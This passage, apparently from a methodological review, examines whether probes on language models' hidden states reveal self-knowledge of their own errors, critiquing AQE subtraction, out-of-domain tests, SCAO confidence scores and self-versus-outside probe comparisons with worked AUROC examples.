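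*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* may provide an example. Simple features of the question, together with token probabilities, predicted correct answers about as well as hidden states did, so subtracting one score from the other would suggest that the hidden states add almost nothing. Adding the hidden states to the simple features raised the AUROC by about 0.05, though the confidence interval included zero. The paper also compared right and wrong attempts at the same question, and a probe gave the right one the higher score in 74 per cent of 73 pairs. Cues in the question can't explain this result, because both attempts share the same question. However, the probe had access to the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and a language model trained on the visible text of those tokens did about as well.

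### What a small encoder misses

When the encoder misses information in the question, AQE is too low and the model's estimated share is too high. Seo and colleagues argue that sBERT captures high-level information as effectively as a large model if the information is simple enough, such as a question's domain. This is reasonable for domains but less convincing for the obscurity of a name or the number of facts one must combine to answer a HotpotQA question.

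The classifier also learns from a limited number of examples, 5,575 on ParaRel and 7,583 on Mintaka. The probe learns from the same number but starts with a much richer description of each question. The probe also benefits because Seo and colleagues chose the LLaMA layer that gave the best accuracy on separate validation questions, while the encoder supplies only one embedding.

The multiple-choice results of Li, Ma and Wang show how much a weak baseline matters. Their first baseline included the text of the option that Llama chose but not Llama's full response. When they added the response, the gain from hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039. About a third of the hidden states' apparent contribution was therefore available in text that the first baseline hadn't used. Replacing sBERT with a stronger outside predictor, such as another language model, could reduce the AQE differences in the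 same way.

### What it learns about the model

AQE could also be too high. Seo and colleagues assume that sBERT, being so small, has very little knowledge and that this knowledge is independent of LLaMA's. The first assumption is plausible, but it doesn't imply the second. A model that can store only a few facts will probably store facts about famous subjects, and LLaMA stores those too.

Every question in Explain is "Please give me an explanation about" followed by a name, such as Simone Biles, District 12 or the Battle of Gettysburg. The encoder can't use the type of question or its phrasing, so the AQE of 69.4 must come from the names. Some of that score will reflect subject matter, since the names come from eight domains, including sports, books and history. Some may reflect familiarity with particular names, which is closer to knowledge. Including that familiarity in AQE is not clearly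 a mistake, since familiarity that different models share counts as question-side information.

The classifier also learns from the marks which questions LLaMA tends to get right or wrong, so AQE changes with the model. On HotpotQA it falls from 70.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 63.8 for the 70-billion one, while on ParaRel it rises from 82.6 to 86.0. The encoder is the same, so the changes reflect what each model gets wrong. AQE is therefore specific to a dataset and a model, and anyone who tests a new model has to recalculate it.

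Subtracting AQE removes the track record's contribution. This is right if the aim is to find evidence of introspection, since outsiders also have access to the track record, but it removes too much if the aim is to isolate all information about LLaMA. The encoder's gaps and its overlap with LLaMA's knowledge bias the estimate in opposite directions, and Seo and colleagues measure neither effect. ParaRel's 6.15 is therefore neither a lower nor an upper limit on the model's share.

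### One contribution out of two

Seo and colleagues describe AQE as "a special case of Shapley analysis". The Shapley value comes from game theory and divides a joint result among those who contributed to it. It considers every order in which the contributors could join and averages what each one adds. With only the question Q and the model M there are two orders, so the model's share is

½ [(v(Q, M) − v(Q)) + (v(M) − v(∅))],

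where v is the score that each combination achieves and v(∅) is the score with no information, which for AUROC is 0.5.

The subtraction gives only the first of the two differences, which is how much the model's information adds to what the question already predicts. Seo and colleagues correctly call this a marginal contribution, but a Shapley value requires both differences. The second requires scoring the model-side information on its own, and nobody can isolate that information.

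The order can matter a great deal. On ParaRel, the probe is 38.8 points above chance. Crediting the question first gives it 32.6 points and leaves 6.2 for the model. If the model-side signal alone has an AUROC of 0.78, as the bell-curve calculation implied, crediting the model first gives it 27.9 points and leaves 10.9 for the question. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 17.0 points for the model and 21.7 for the question. On the same data, this gives the model nearly three times the share it gets when the question is credited first.

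A probe supports self-awareness only if it provides something that the question doesn't. The marginal contribution measures this, so it is still more relevant here than the Shapley value. However, 6.15 is not the model's fair share of the probe's success.

### Confidence scores

Some methods predict errors from a single number instead of a hidden state. Seo and colleagues tested one that averages the probabilities LLaMA assigns to its top candidates for the first token of the answer. Its AUROC was 71.0 on ParaRel and 64.9 on Mintaka. Subtracting AQE would give −11.6 and −1.8, but an amount of self-awareness can't be negative.

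Seo and colleagues don't apply AQE to confidence scores because, they argue, one number can't hold high-level information such as a question's domain and type. Subtracting AQE is fair only if the predictor had access to the question-side information that AQE measures. A hidden state with 4,096 numbers plausibly has that access, but a confidence score can hold very little of this information, so subtracting the whole AQE would penalise it for information it doesn't contain.

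However, they go too far in stating that confidence methods lack question-side information. In the geography and history example, the predictor's output was also a single number, 0.2 or 0.8, and it depended only on the subject. Real confidence scores may partly work this way. For instance, a yes-or-no question leaves few plausible first words, so the top candidates may get high probabilities whether or not the model knows the answer. On ParaRel, the AUROC of the confidence score falls from 71.0 to 59.5 when the test questions come from other domains, which suggests that the original mix of domains had raised the AUROC.

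This affects SCAO, which has the model answer in one word before measuring its confidence. Seo and colleagues credit SCAO with capturing a substantial amount of model-side information, but they have no AQE difference to support that claim when SCAO is used without a probe. They could test it by training one classifier on the question embeddings and another on the same embeddings plus the confidence score. If the second classifier did better on new questions, the score would contain information that the first couldn't get from the question. The same comparison would work whether the model-side signal is one number or 4,096.

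## Testing a detector on domains it was not trained on

Testing a probe on subjects absent from its training can show whether it relies on cues in the questions. If the probe has learned only that the model is weak in history, it will have no basis for ranking questions about video games.

### Removing domains and question types

Seo and colleagues use out-of-domain regrouping, which re-splits a dataset so that no subject domain appears in both the training and test questions. ParaRel's 31 domains come in two groups, of 15 and 16. The probe always trains on questions from the group of 15. The original test uses other questions from those 15 domains, and the regrouped test uses questions from the other 16. For Mintaka and Explain, which have eight domains each, Seo and colleagues train the probe on books, films, music and sports and test it on history, geography, politics and video games.

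They also removed yes/no and numerical questions from Mintaka and "comparison" questions from HotpotQA. Comparison questions ask for a yes or no or for a choice between two options.

The table gives results for LLaMA-3-8B, with AUROC again multiplied by 100. It shows the corrected differences for the original Mintaka and HotpotQA.

| Dataset | Change to the test | Probe | AQE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
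| ParaRel | new domains | 88.8 → 70.3 | 82.6 → 57.6 | 6.2 → 12.8 |
| Explain | new domains | 84.7 → 68.6 | 69.4 → 61.9 | 15.3 → 6.7 |
| Mintaka | fewer question types | 77.1 → 75.7 | 66.7 → 64.1 | 10.4 → 11.6 |
| Mintaka | fewer question types and new domains | 77.1 → 72.8 | 66.7 → 61.6 | 10.4 → 11.2 |
| HotpotQA | fewer question types | 80.6 → 73.2 | 70.1 → 55.4 | 10.4 → 17.8 |

On ParaRel, the question-only classifier lost 25 points, leaving it not far above chance, and the probe lost 18. We would expect these drops if both had relied heavily on the domain, and they are Seo and colleagues' best evidence that such a cue can produce a high score. The results for LLaMA-3-70B were similar, with the probe falling from 89.9 to 68.7 and AQE from 86.0 to 53.3.

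On Explain, by contrast, the probe lost 16 points but AQE lost only 7.5, so the gap between them more than halved. Much of the probe's drop therefore came from relying on something the question-only classifier never had. This may have been a cue in the question too subtle for the small encoder to detect, or a real signal about LLaMA that works for films and books but not for history. Seo and colleagues conclude that methods based on hidden states generalise poorly when a model writes long answers.

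The fall could also come from having less training data. Leaving out four of Explain's eight domains roughly halves the training set, to about 3,800 names. Training a probe on a random half of the questions from all eight domains would show how much of the fall this explains. ParaRel doesn't have this problem, because its training questions stay the same.

The HotpotQA results are the least trustworthy. Seo and colleagues report that LLaMA answered 68 per cent of one question type and 85 per cent of the other correctly, but only 33 per cent of questions overall, which is impossible if these are the only two types. The probe's advantage over the question-only classifier also differs greatly between the two performance measures. With comparison questions removed, it is 17.8 points in AUROC but only 0.28 points in accuracy.

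### A larger difference from the same probe

The difference between the probe and AQE grew in three of the four datasets. Seo and colleagues infer that probes rely more on model-side information when the question provides less information. This can't be the explanation on ParaRel, because the probe trains on the same questions in both versions and so learns the same thing, while only the test questions differ.

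A better explanation is the ceiling on AUROC, which makes the same signal add less to a question-only score of 82.6 than to one of 57.6. The bell-curve formula for two independent signals can roughly correct for this. For the regrouped ParaRel, it gives z_M² = 0.53² − 0.19² ≈ 0.25, so the model-side signal alone would have an AUROC of 0.69, down from 0.78 on the original ParaRel. The implied AUROC also falls on Explain (from 0.81 to 0.65), Mintaka (0.73 to 0.70) and HotpotQA (0.75 to 0.73). The calculation is only an illustration, but it shows that the gain over the question-only score can grow while the model-side signal weakens.

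Regrouping also changes what AQE measures. It now measures only how much a classifier can predict about the test questions using cues from other domains, not how much the test questions themselves reveal. ParaRel's 16 test domains may differ from one another in difficulty as much as the first 15 do. If so, a question-only classifier trained on those 16 could score far above 57.6.

The original ParaRel score may be slightly too high because it may come from the validation questions, which were also used to choose the layer. Seo and colleagues list 5,575 training questions, 5,584 validation questions and 13,974 test questions, which together make up the whole dataset. If the 13,974 are the ones from the 16 new domains, the original test must have used the validation questions. Choosing among only a few dozen layers using more than 5,000 questions can account for very little of the 18-point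 fall.

### Confidence in a one-word answer

Seo and colleagues also propose Semantic Compression by Answering in One word (SCAO), a method that depends much less on training. SCAO adds the instruction "You must answer in only one word" to the question, then averages the probabilities of the model's top candidates for the first token of the answer.

The one-word instruction is meant to stop the model from opening with words that don't depend on what it knows. Asked to explain *Breaking Dawn*, LLaMA normally starts by repeating the title and gives that start a high probability. Asked for one word, its first choice is "Tw", the beginning of "Twilight", the name of the series. Seo and colleagues report in their text that LLaMA's first choice repeated part of the subject's name for 84.5 per cent of Explain's 2,152 test questions under the normal prompt and 12.1 per cent under the one-word prompt.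 Their table reverses the two figures, but the *Breaking Dawn* example matches the text.

They use only the first token because later tokens can be highly probable just because of the tokens before them. In their example, a model answers a question about Obama with "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". The probability of "Harry Potter" is close to zero, but after those words the rest of the title is almost certain. Averaging over the whole answer would hide the low probability at the start.

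On ParaRel, SCAO's AUROC rises from 69.2 to 73.1 with the new domains, above the probe's 70.3. SCAO also scores higher than the probe on the regrouped Mintaka (75.5 versus 72.8) and slightly higher on HotpotQA without comparison questions (73.8 versus 73.2). On Explain, its AUROC stays low, at 62.9 before regrouping and 62.3 after.

SCAO's AUROC rose from 69.2 to 73.1 because the new test questions suit it better, not because it works better on unfamiliar subjects. The only thing it learns from the training data that affects its AUROC is how many candidates to average, so it has almost nothing that could fail to transfer. Without the one-word instruction, the same kind of confidence score fell by 11.5 points on the same questions. Changing the test questions can therefore raise or lower a score a lot, which may explain some of the probe's 18-point fall.

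SCAO seems to contain information that a probe misses in new domains. On the regrouped ParaRel, adding SCAO to the probe raised the AUROC from 70.3 to 76.1, while adding the ordinary confidence score raised it to 73.1. On the original ParaRel, adding SCAO raised it only from 88.8 to 89.0. On the regrouped Mintaka, however, adding the probe to SCAO lowered the AUROC slightly, to 74.9.

### What a fall or a steady score can mean

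A probe's score may fall in new domains because a shortcut it learned in training no longer works. But the score can also fall if the hidden states contain a real signal about the model's knowledge in a form the probe didn't learn to detect, or if the new questions are harder to rank.

Retraining can help to tell these cases apart. Suppose a probe scores 0.88 in its training domains and 0.70 in new ones. Researchers could train a fresh probe and a fresh question-only predictor on some questions from the new domains and test both on the rest. These are invented results:

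| Fresh probe | Fresh question-only predictor | Likely reason for the fall to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.55 | The new questions are harder to rank. |
| 0.88 | 0.86 | The first probe used cues in the questions, and the new domains have different cues. |
| 0.88 | 0.60 | The hidden states contain a signal that the question-only predictor lacks, but it takes a different form in the new domains. |

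Seo and colleagues ran neither of these tests. They trained their question-only classifier on the old domains, which shows whether its cues carry over to new ones. This comparison is still necessary, because a probe's score in new domains is not evidence of self-knowledge if a question-only predictor does equally well on the same split.

A steady score across domains does not prove self-knowledge either. Regrouping removes cues specific to one subject, but questions about obscure names are hard in history, sport and music alike, so a probe that has learned to recognise an obscure singer could also recognise an obscure politician. sBERT may be too small to reveal this.

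The test questions still come from a mixture of domains. On the regrouped ParaRel, a predictor can therefore raise its AUROC by distinguishing the harder of the 16 domains from the easier ones, unless researchers compare answers only within a domain.

Finally, one split may be unusually easy or hard. Mintaka's eight domains can form two groups of four in 70 ways, counting which group is for training, and Seo and colleagues report one of them. That split puts most of popular culture in the training set, and training on geography and politics instead might give a different result. Small probes take little compute to train, so researchers could run all 70 splits. ParaRel has far too many possible splits to run them all, but a few dozen random ones would show whether 70.3 is typical.

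### From trivia to cities, birth years and sums

The most encouraging results come from a very simple probe. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) took the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. They averaged the states separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and for those it got wrong, then used the difference between the two averages as a direction, as Lee and colleagues did with prepared answers. A new question's score is the position of its hidden state along that direction. They calculated the direction from TriviaQA alone, for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and tested it on other kinds of question.

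For comparison, they trained question-only predictors on the same trivia questions, using embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large with 3,072 numbers per question. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models, with logistic regression as the question-only predictor.

| Test questions | Direction from hidden states | Question-only predictor |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 |
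| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 |

On trivia, the question-only predictor did better. With boosted decision trees, a more flexible classifier, its average AUROC was 0.86. So whether a probe or a question-only predictor scores higher can depend on which probe and which predictor researchers choose.

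Outside trivia, the order reversed, and the direction beat the question-only predictor in 23 of 24 comparisons on people, cities, arithmetic and medals. The cues in the embeddings that helped on trivia were of limited use elsewhere, while the direction captured something in the hidden states that carried over. These questions are a much harder test than Mintaka's because they differ from the training questions in form as well as subject.

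Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues call what carried over to new domains a genuine signal of "self-competence" that is absent from the surface meaning of the question. The results support the claim about surface meaning better than the claim about self-competence. Among one model's correct answers about birth years, the highest-scoring concerned Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and the lowest-scoring concerned Jim Carter, an actor, and David Keith, a film-maker. A direction that tracks how familiar a name is would produce the same pattern, and it would also work for cities. Familiarity may even help with arithmetic, since large numbers are both rarer in text and harder to add. Einstein's name would count as familiar in most language models, so a good transfer score doesn't yet show that the signal reflects one particular model's abilities.

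Scores went up as well as down. The direction did better on cities (0.84) than on the trivia it came from (0.78), probably because the city questions are easier to rank. It is unlikely that the direction works better outside its original domain.

The failure on GSM8K shows why a probe trained on the target questions is useful. With the trivia direction, accuracy was about 0.50 for every model, the same as making one fixed prediction every time if right and wrong answers counted equally. With a direction calculated from GSM8K itself, accuracy averaged 0.66. So the hidden states contain information that predicts success on these problems, but the trivia direction misses it. However, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues don't report a predictor trained on GSM8K using only the question text, so the 0.66 could come from cues such as the length of a problem.

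A direction can also transfer to a new domain when its threshold does not. For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction ranked the city questions well, with an AUROC of 0.84. But the threshold chosen on trivia gave an accuracy of 0.50 on cities, no better than always guessing the same label. Calculating both the direction and the threshold from city questions raised the accuracy to 0.77. Someone who looked only at the AUROC would not have known that the detector was useless on cities without a new threshold.

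The choice of layer also affects transfer. For Llama 3.3 70B, layer 76 of 80 gave the best results on trivia, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used it throughout. At layer 32, the trivia direction would have scored 0.98 instead of 0.84 on arithmetic and 0.63 instead of 0.50 on GSM8K. These higher scores overestimate transfer, because finding the best layer required the answers to the test questions, but they show that part of the failure on GSM8K came from reading the wrong layer.

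### Percentage gains on scores near chance

*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, by Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, presents CLAP, a probe designed to avoid choosing a layer. It takes the hidden states from every layer at the end of a finished answer and compresses each to 128 numbers. A small transformer, the type of network used in language models, then learns how much weight to give each layer. According to the abstract, CLAP "maintains high reliability" on data unlike its training data.

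Suresh and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and three sets of simple facts about cities, sports players and film casts. They trained on one set and tested on another, which gives 20 pairs and guards against a lucky split better than a single regrouping does. However, their main results are the percentage improvements of their probe, CLAP, over other probes, averaged over all 20 pairs. Compared with a probe on the last layer, CLAP gained between 0.9 and 6.3 per cent, depending on the model. Compared with a probe on the layer that did best in the training domain, its results ranged from a gain of 3.6 per cent to a loss of 1.6 per cent.

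A percentage gain doesn't show how reliable a detector is unless we know the score it started from. A 5 per cent gain on an AUROC of 0.55, for example, gives only 0.58. Suresh and colleagues report some AUROCs in other tables, and those for Llama-7B are low outside the training domain. When trained on trivia, CLAP scored 0.82 on new trivia questions but 0.57 on cities. When trained on Natural Questions, it scored 0.87 on the same kind of question but 0.56 on cities. A simpler probe that used all layers without weighting them by attention also scored 0.57 or 0.58 when moved from trivia to cities, so CLAP's design made no visible difference there.

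With Gemma-2B, CLAP scored 0.79 on the same transfer from trivia to cities, compared with 0.76 on trivia itself. The best competing method scored 0.72 on cities. So CLAP can transfer well with one model and score near chance with another on the same pair of datasets. An average over 20 pairs could hide just as much variation between datasets.

The labels could also help a detector of finished answers transfer between datasets. For the trivia questions and Natural Questions, Suresh and colleagues labelled answers by their word overlap with the reference. If such a rule penalises long answers in every dataset, a probe that learns to flag long answers in one dataset can do the same in the next. They took the rule from earlier work, which had found that such labels agreed with human ones in 96 per cent of cases. That check is only partly reassuring here because it covered the earlier work's answers,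 not the ones Suresh and colleagues labelled.

### One truth direction or many

Research on true and false statements helps explain why transfer is so uneven. The model reads prepared statements in these experiments, so they don't test whether it can foresee its own errors. But they use the same kind of probe, and researchers have studied transfer in more detail in this setting.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. On the same kind of statement with a "not" in it, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning that they scored the false statement higher than the true one in almost every pair. Reversing their output would therefore sort the negated statements almost perfectly, so the early layers did hold the information needed to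 tell them apart. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both sets of statements.

A researcher might have concluded from layer 6 alone that the probe had learned a worthless shortcut, or from a middle layer alone that it was a general truth detector. A complete failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a signal.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found that probes often failed when moved to another dataset but could carry over to tasks that needed similar skills, according to the summary by Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025). This fits the results of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, whose trivia direction worked for facts about people and cities but not for word problems.

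*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why probes sometimes transfer to new domains and sometimes fail. It tested probes on five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and on several kinds of lying. Some truth-related directions in the hidden states were common to all the domains, some were shared by only a few, and others belonged to just one. A probe trained on one domain can learn any mixture of the directions that work there, and how well it transfers depends on that mixture.

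The similarity between two probes' directions predicted almost exactly how well one would work in the other's domain, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). The similarity measure, Mahalanobis cosine, accounts for hidden states varying more in some directions than in others. Some of this fit is expected, because probes with similar directions give similar scores to the same statement. The result can help researchers predict transfer but not identify what a shared direction represents, because many domains could also share a direction for familiar names.

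Haller and colleagues argue that moving a trained probe to new data tests the probe more than the model. They instead trained and tested new probes on altered statements, so a mismatch between training and test data couldn't cause a low score. They altered the statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, reversing the word order like Yoda from *Star Wars*, inserting negation, and translating them into French and Spanish. They analysed more than 2,000 probes on ten models.

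On simple statements in their original wording, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96. Negation did not affect the scores of newly trained non-linear probes. Haller and colleagues conclude that earlier failures on negated statements came from the trained probes, not from the information in the hidden states. Typos, stray punctuation and unusual word order lowered the scores, and lowered them more when the model assigned the altered statement a lower probability. Translation also lowered the scores, although it didn't make the statements measurably less probable.

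Retraining fixes only some failures. In the rest, the signal has become weaker or harder for a probe to find, and a better choice of training domain would not restore it. The signal declined about as much for exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, so the effect isn't limited to facts the model never learned. It also varied by subject. True and false statements about sociology and marketing stayed fairly easy to separate, while those about world history were easy to separate at first but quickly became harder.

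Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is itself shallow. The results don't require that conclusion, because some of the changes to the statements may have obscured or altered their meaning. A typo in an unusual name can leave a reader unsure who the statement is about, and a machine translation can make a true statement false. Even if the models' knowledge is not shallow, the results matter for hallucination benchmarks, which mostly consist of neatly worded questions. A probe that transfers from clean trivia questions to clean history questions may still do much worse when a user asks in French and makes typos.

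## Whether another model predicts the errors equally well

The third premise requires the extra information to be about the model being tested. The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues derived from trivia questions may reflect only how familiar a name is to language models in general. Researchers can check this by giving a second model the same questions and testing whether its hidden states predict the first model's errors equally well.

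A self-probe predicts the answering model's errors from that model's own hidden states, while an outside probe predicts them from another model's hidden states. Both are trained on whether the answering model's answers were correct. If the outside probe does equally well, the self-probe's score is no evidence that the answering model has private information about its errors, because the outside probe got the same score without access to that model's hidden states. Equal performance doesn't rule out private information, though, since the two probes may use different cues.

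This is a harder test than subtracting AQE, because the outsider is a full language model instead of a small sentence encoder.

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B. They trained each model to predict its own successes and, separately, the other's. The models were about equally good at predicting A's successes, but B was better than A at predicting B's. The researchers called the results "mixed but encouraging".

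### Models trained to predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the comparison on a larger scale. They collected free-form answers from ten models with roughly 3 to 72 billion parameters, mainly to questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, but also from TriviaQA. Another model marked the answers using the answer key. For each target model, the researchers fine-tuned a language model on about 10,000 marked examples to output "yes" or "no" to whether the named target would answer correctly. They then tested this predictor on about 3,500 other examples.

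These are the AUROCs for the two largest models when the predictor saw only the exam question:

| Predictor | Qwen2.5-72B's errors | Llama3-70B's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

Qwen predicted both models' errors slightly better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. To illustrate this, they report that Llama predicted its own results with 77.6 per cent accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 per cent. The AUROCs are much better evidence than these accuracies, because Llama answered 78.3 per cent of the exam correctly, so always guessing "right" would have been about as accurate as either model.

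These results are also consistent with a small self-advantage. Qwen may be the better predictor in general, and one model's errors may be easier to predict than the other's. Both effects cancel if we compare averages: the two self-predictions average 0.755 and the two cross-predictions 0.743, a difference of about 0.01. The same calculation gives 0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. All three differences favour self-prediction, but they are tiny, and Xiao and colleagues give no confidence intervals for them.

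When the predictors could also read the target's answer, Qwen detected Llama's errors with an AUROC of 0.875, while Llama detected its own with an AUROC of 0.788. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answered 83.5 per cent of the exam correctly. A predictor that knows the right answer can compare it with the target's. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B judged four other models better than those models judged themselves, and better than it judged itself. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) had found that Mistral models were often better than LLaMA models at estimating whether LLaMA's answers were correct.

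Some detectors assess written answers without using the answering model's internal states. Singh (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, used seven outside models to read the text and found that their AUROCs differed by only 2.3 points, although the largest model was eighteen times the size of the smallest. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 for outside models reading answers based on retrieved documents, but does not compare them with a probe on the answering model's states.

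*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) compares a model's own hidden states with another model's for finding where in a text a hallucination begins. With one type of classifier, the hidden states of a 1.7-billion-parameter model located these points in Mistral-7B's text better than Mistral's own states did, but with two other types they did slightly worse. The test data contained only 57 tokens where a hallucination began.

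Xiao and colleagues also trained a single predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the results of eight models. Given only the question, it predicted Llama3.1-8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.735 for a predictor trained only on Llama's results. The combined predictor had eight times as many examples, but results from seven other models would hardly help unless models tended to fail on the same questions.

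Two further results also support the conclusion that, on this exam, most of what predicts an error is common to many language models. With the answers visible, the combined predictor scored 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, a model absent from its training data, while a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own results scored 0.853. In a version given the question and the chosen option, leaving out the target's name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

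### Self-probes and outside probes on full test sets

Ashuach and colleagues also study probes that predict errors before the model answers. They use each of their three main models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, as a target and as an outsider for the other two. They add Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which only turns text into numbers, as another outsider.

Three of the five datasets test factual knowledge: Mintaka (4,000 questions), TriviaQA (10,000) and HotpotQA (10,000). The other two test mathematics: MATH (10,000 problems) and GSM1K (1,000 school-level word problems). The models answered the factual questions without supporting documents. They could write up to 2,048 tokens of working for the mathematical problems.

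The researchers saved hidden states from every fifth layer at the last token of the question and trained a logistic regression on each of these layers. They repeated the training ten times, each time holding out a different tenth of the questions, and averaged the AUROCs over layers. The self-advantage is the self-probe's AUROC minus the best outside probe's AUROC.

On the full test sets, Llama and Qwen had no reliable self-advantage on any dataset. Gemma had an advantage of about 0.02 on the factual datasets, but its hidden states were also the best source for predicting other models' errors. Ashuach and colleagues count Gemma as the best outsider in seven of nine factual cases, but it can be an outsider in only six, so the count must include Gemma's predictions of its own errors. Even so, Gemma's advantage probably reflects generally better representations of the questions rather than special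 information about itself.

In mathematics, outside probes and the embedding model did as well as the self-probes. The results so far agree with those of Xiao and colleagues.

### What agreement gives an outsider

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that outside probes do well because models tend to get the same questions right. Pairs of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the mathematical ones.

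Suppose the target and an outside model each answer half of 100 questions correctly and agree on 80.

| | Outsider right | Outsider wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target right | 40 | 10 |
| Target wrong | 10 | 40 |

Suppose a probe detects perfectly whether the other model will be right but detects nothing else. Out of 100 questions, it gives a risk score of 1 to the 50 that the other model gets wrong and 0 to the rest. The two models share 40 errors, so 40 of the target's 50 wrong answers score 1 and 40 of its 50 right answers score 0. Of the 2,500 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the probe ranks 40 × 40 = 1,600 correctly and 10 × 10 = 100 incorrectly, and the other 800 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the probe's AUROC for the target's errors is (1,600 + 400) / 2,500 = 0.80.

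A model with perfect knowledge of itself and no knowledge of the target model would reach an AUROC high enough to attract attention in this field, because its self-knowledge would substitute for the target's.

In general, if t is the share of the target's wrong answers on which the outsider is also wrong, and f is the share of the target's right answers on which the outsider is wrong, the AUROC is

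AUROC = ½(1 + t − f).

In the example, t is 0.8 and f is 0.2. The agreement rate alone doesn't determine the AUROC. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors, agree on 82 per cent of questions (0.9² + 0.1²), but t and f are both 0.1, so knowing whether the outsider is right gives an AUROC of only 0.5.

### Questions on which the models disagree

A disagreement subset contains only the questions that one model answers correctly and the other wrongly. Ashuach and colleagues trained their probes on full training sets but scored them only on these questions, which made up 16 to 24 per cent of the factual datasets, depending on the pair of models. The example has 20 such questions.

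On these questions, the self-probes outperformed the best outside probes in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. Every difference was statistically significant, both with logistic regression and with a small neural network. Ashuach and colleagues report that the advantage was about 5 per cent of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect 1. For an outside probe with an AUROC of 0.50, that is an increase of only 0.025.

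The paper's appendix repeats the test with the larger Qwen-3-32B as an additional outside model. It gives each self-advantage both in AUROC and as a percentage of the remaining distance. We can calculate the outside probe's score from these two figures, except in two entries where the differences are too close to zero.

| Target and dataset | Outside probe, all questions | Self-advantage | Outside probe, disagreements | Self-advantage |
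|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Mintaka | 0.74 | +0.017 | 0.55 | +0.023 |
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.73 | +0.018 | 0.50 | +0.034 |
| Gemma, HotpotQA | 0.76 | +0.021 | 0.48 | +0.025 |
| Llama, Mintaka | – | +0.002 | 0.50 | +0.032 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | – | 0.000 | 0.49 | +0.018 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 0.79 | −0.012 | 0.52 | +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Mintaka | 0.75 | −0.005 | 0.50 | +0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | −0.010 | 0.56 | +0.015 |
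| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.81 | −0.007 | 0.56 | +0.015 |

The self-probes are better, but on the disagreements they score only between about 0.50 and 0.57, so they can barely rank the target's errors. At the best layer for each probe, the self-advantage is larger, between 0.030 and 0.081, but the self-probes still score below 0.60.

The larger outside model also weakens the result on Mintaka, where Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B no longer have a significant self-advantage. Qwen-3-32B has no self-advantage on Mintaka either, but it has small, significant ones on TriviaQA and HotpotQA when the scores are averaged over layers. According to the appendix's text, both remain significant at the best layer, but its table marks only the one on HotpotQA as significant.

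Marking errors may partly explain the low scores. The researchers marked an output correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it, the same rule that produced 2 errors in 100 marks for Snyder and colleagues. If 2 per cent of each model's marks were wrong, and the errors were independent, at least 300 of the 1,600 to 2,300 disagreements on TriviaQA would be false. Such errors push every probe's score towards 0.5, so they may also hide part of a real self-advantage.

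The self-advantage is about zero in the early layers, appears between roughly a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, and then tends to grow. Ashuach and colleagues point out that this pattern fits a model gradually retrieving a fact from memory. A quirk of wording would be unlikely to produce it, because early layers already represent wording well. But the evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not alter the states to see whether the answers changed.

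In mathematics, self-probes had no advantage even on the disagreements. On GSM1K, outside probes usually did better, and at the best layer Gemma's self-probe trailed by 0.145. That figure is not very reliable, because each GSM1K subset contains only 142 to 216 questions. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a mathematical problem's difficulty depends on its structure, which any model can detect. Timing may also matter, because the probes used the model's state at the end of the question, before it had begun its working, and that state may not reflect mistakes made later.

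### Does choosing disagreements handicap the outsider?

In the example with 100 questions, a probe that perfectly predicts whether the outsider is right has an AUROC of 0.80 on the full set. On the 20 disagreements, its AUROC is 0, because the target is wrong on every question the probe marks as safe and right on every question it marks as risky. Random scores would get 0.5.

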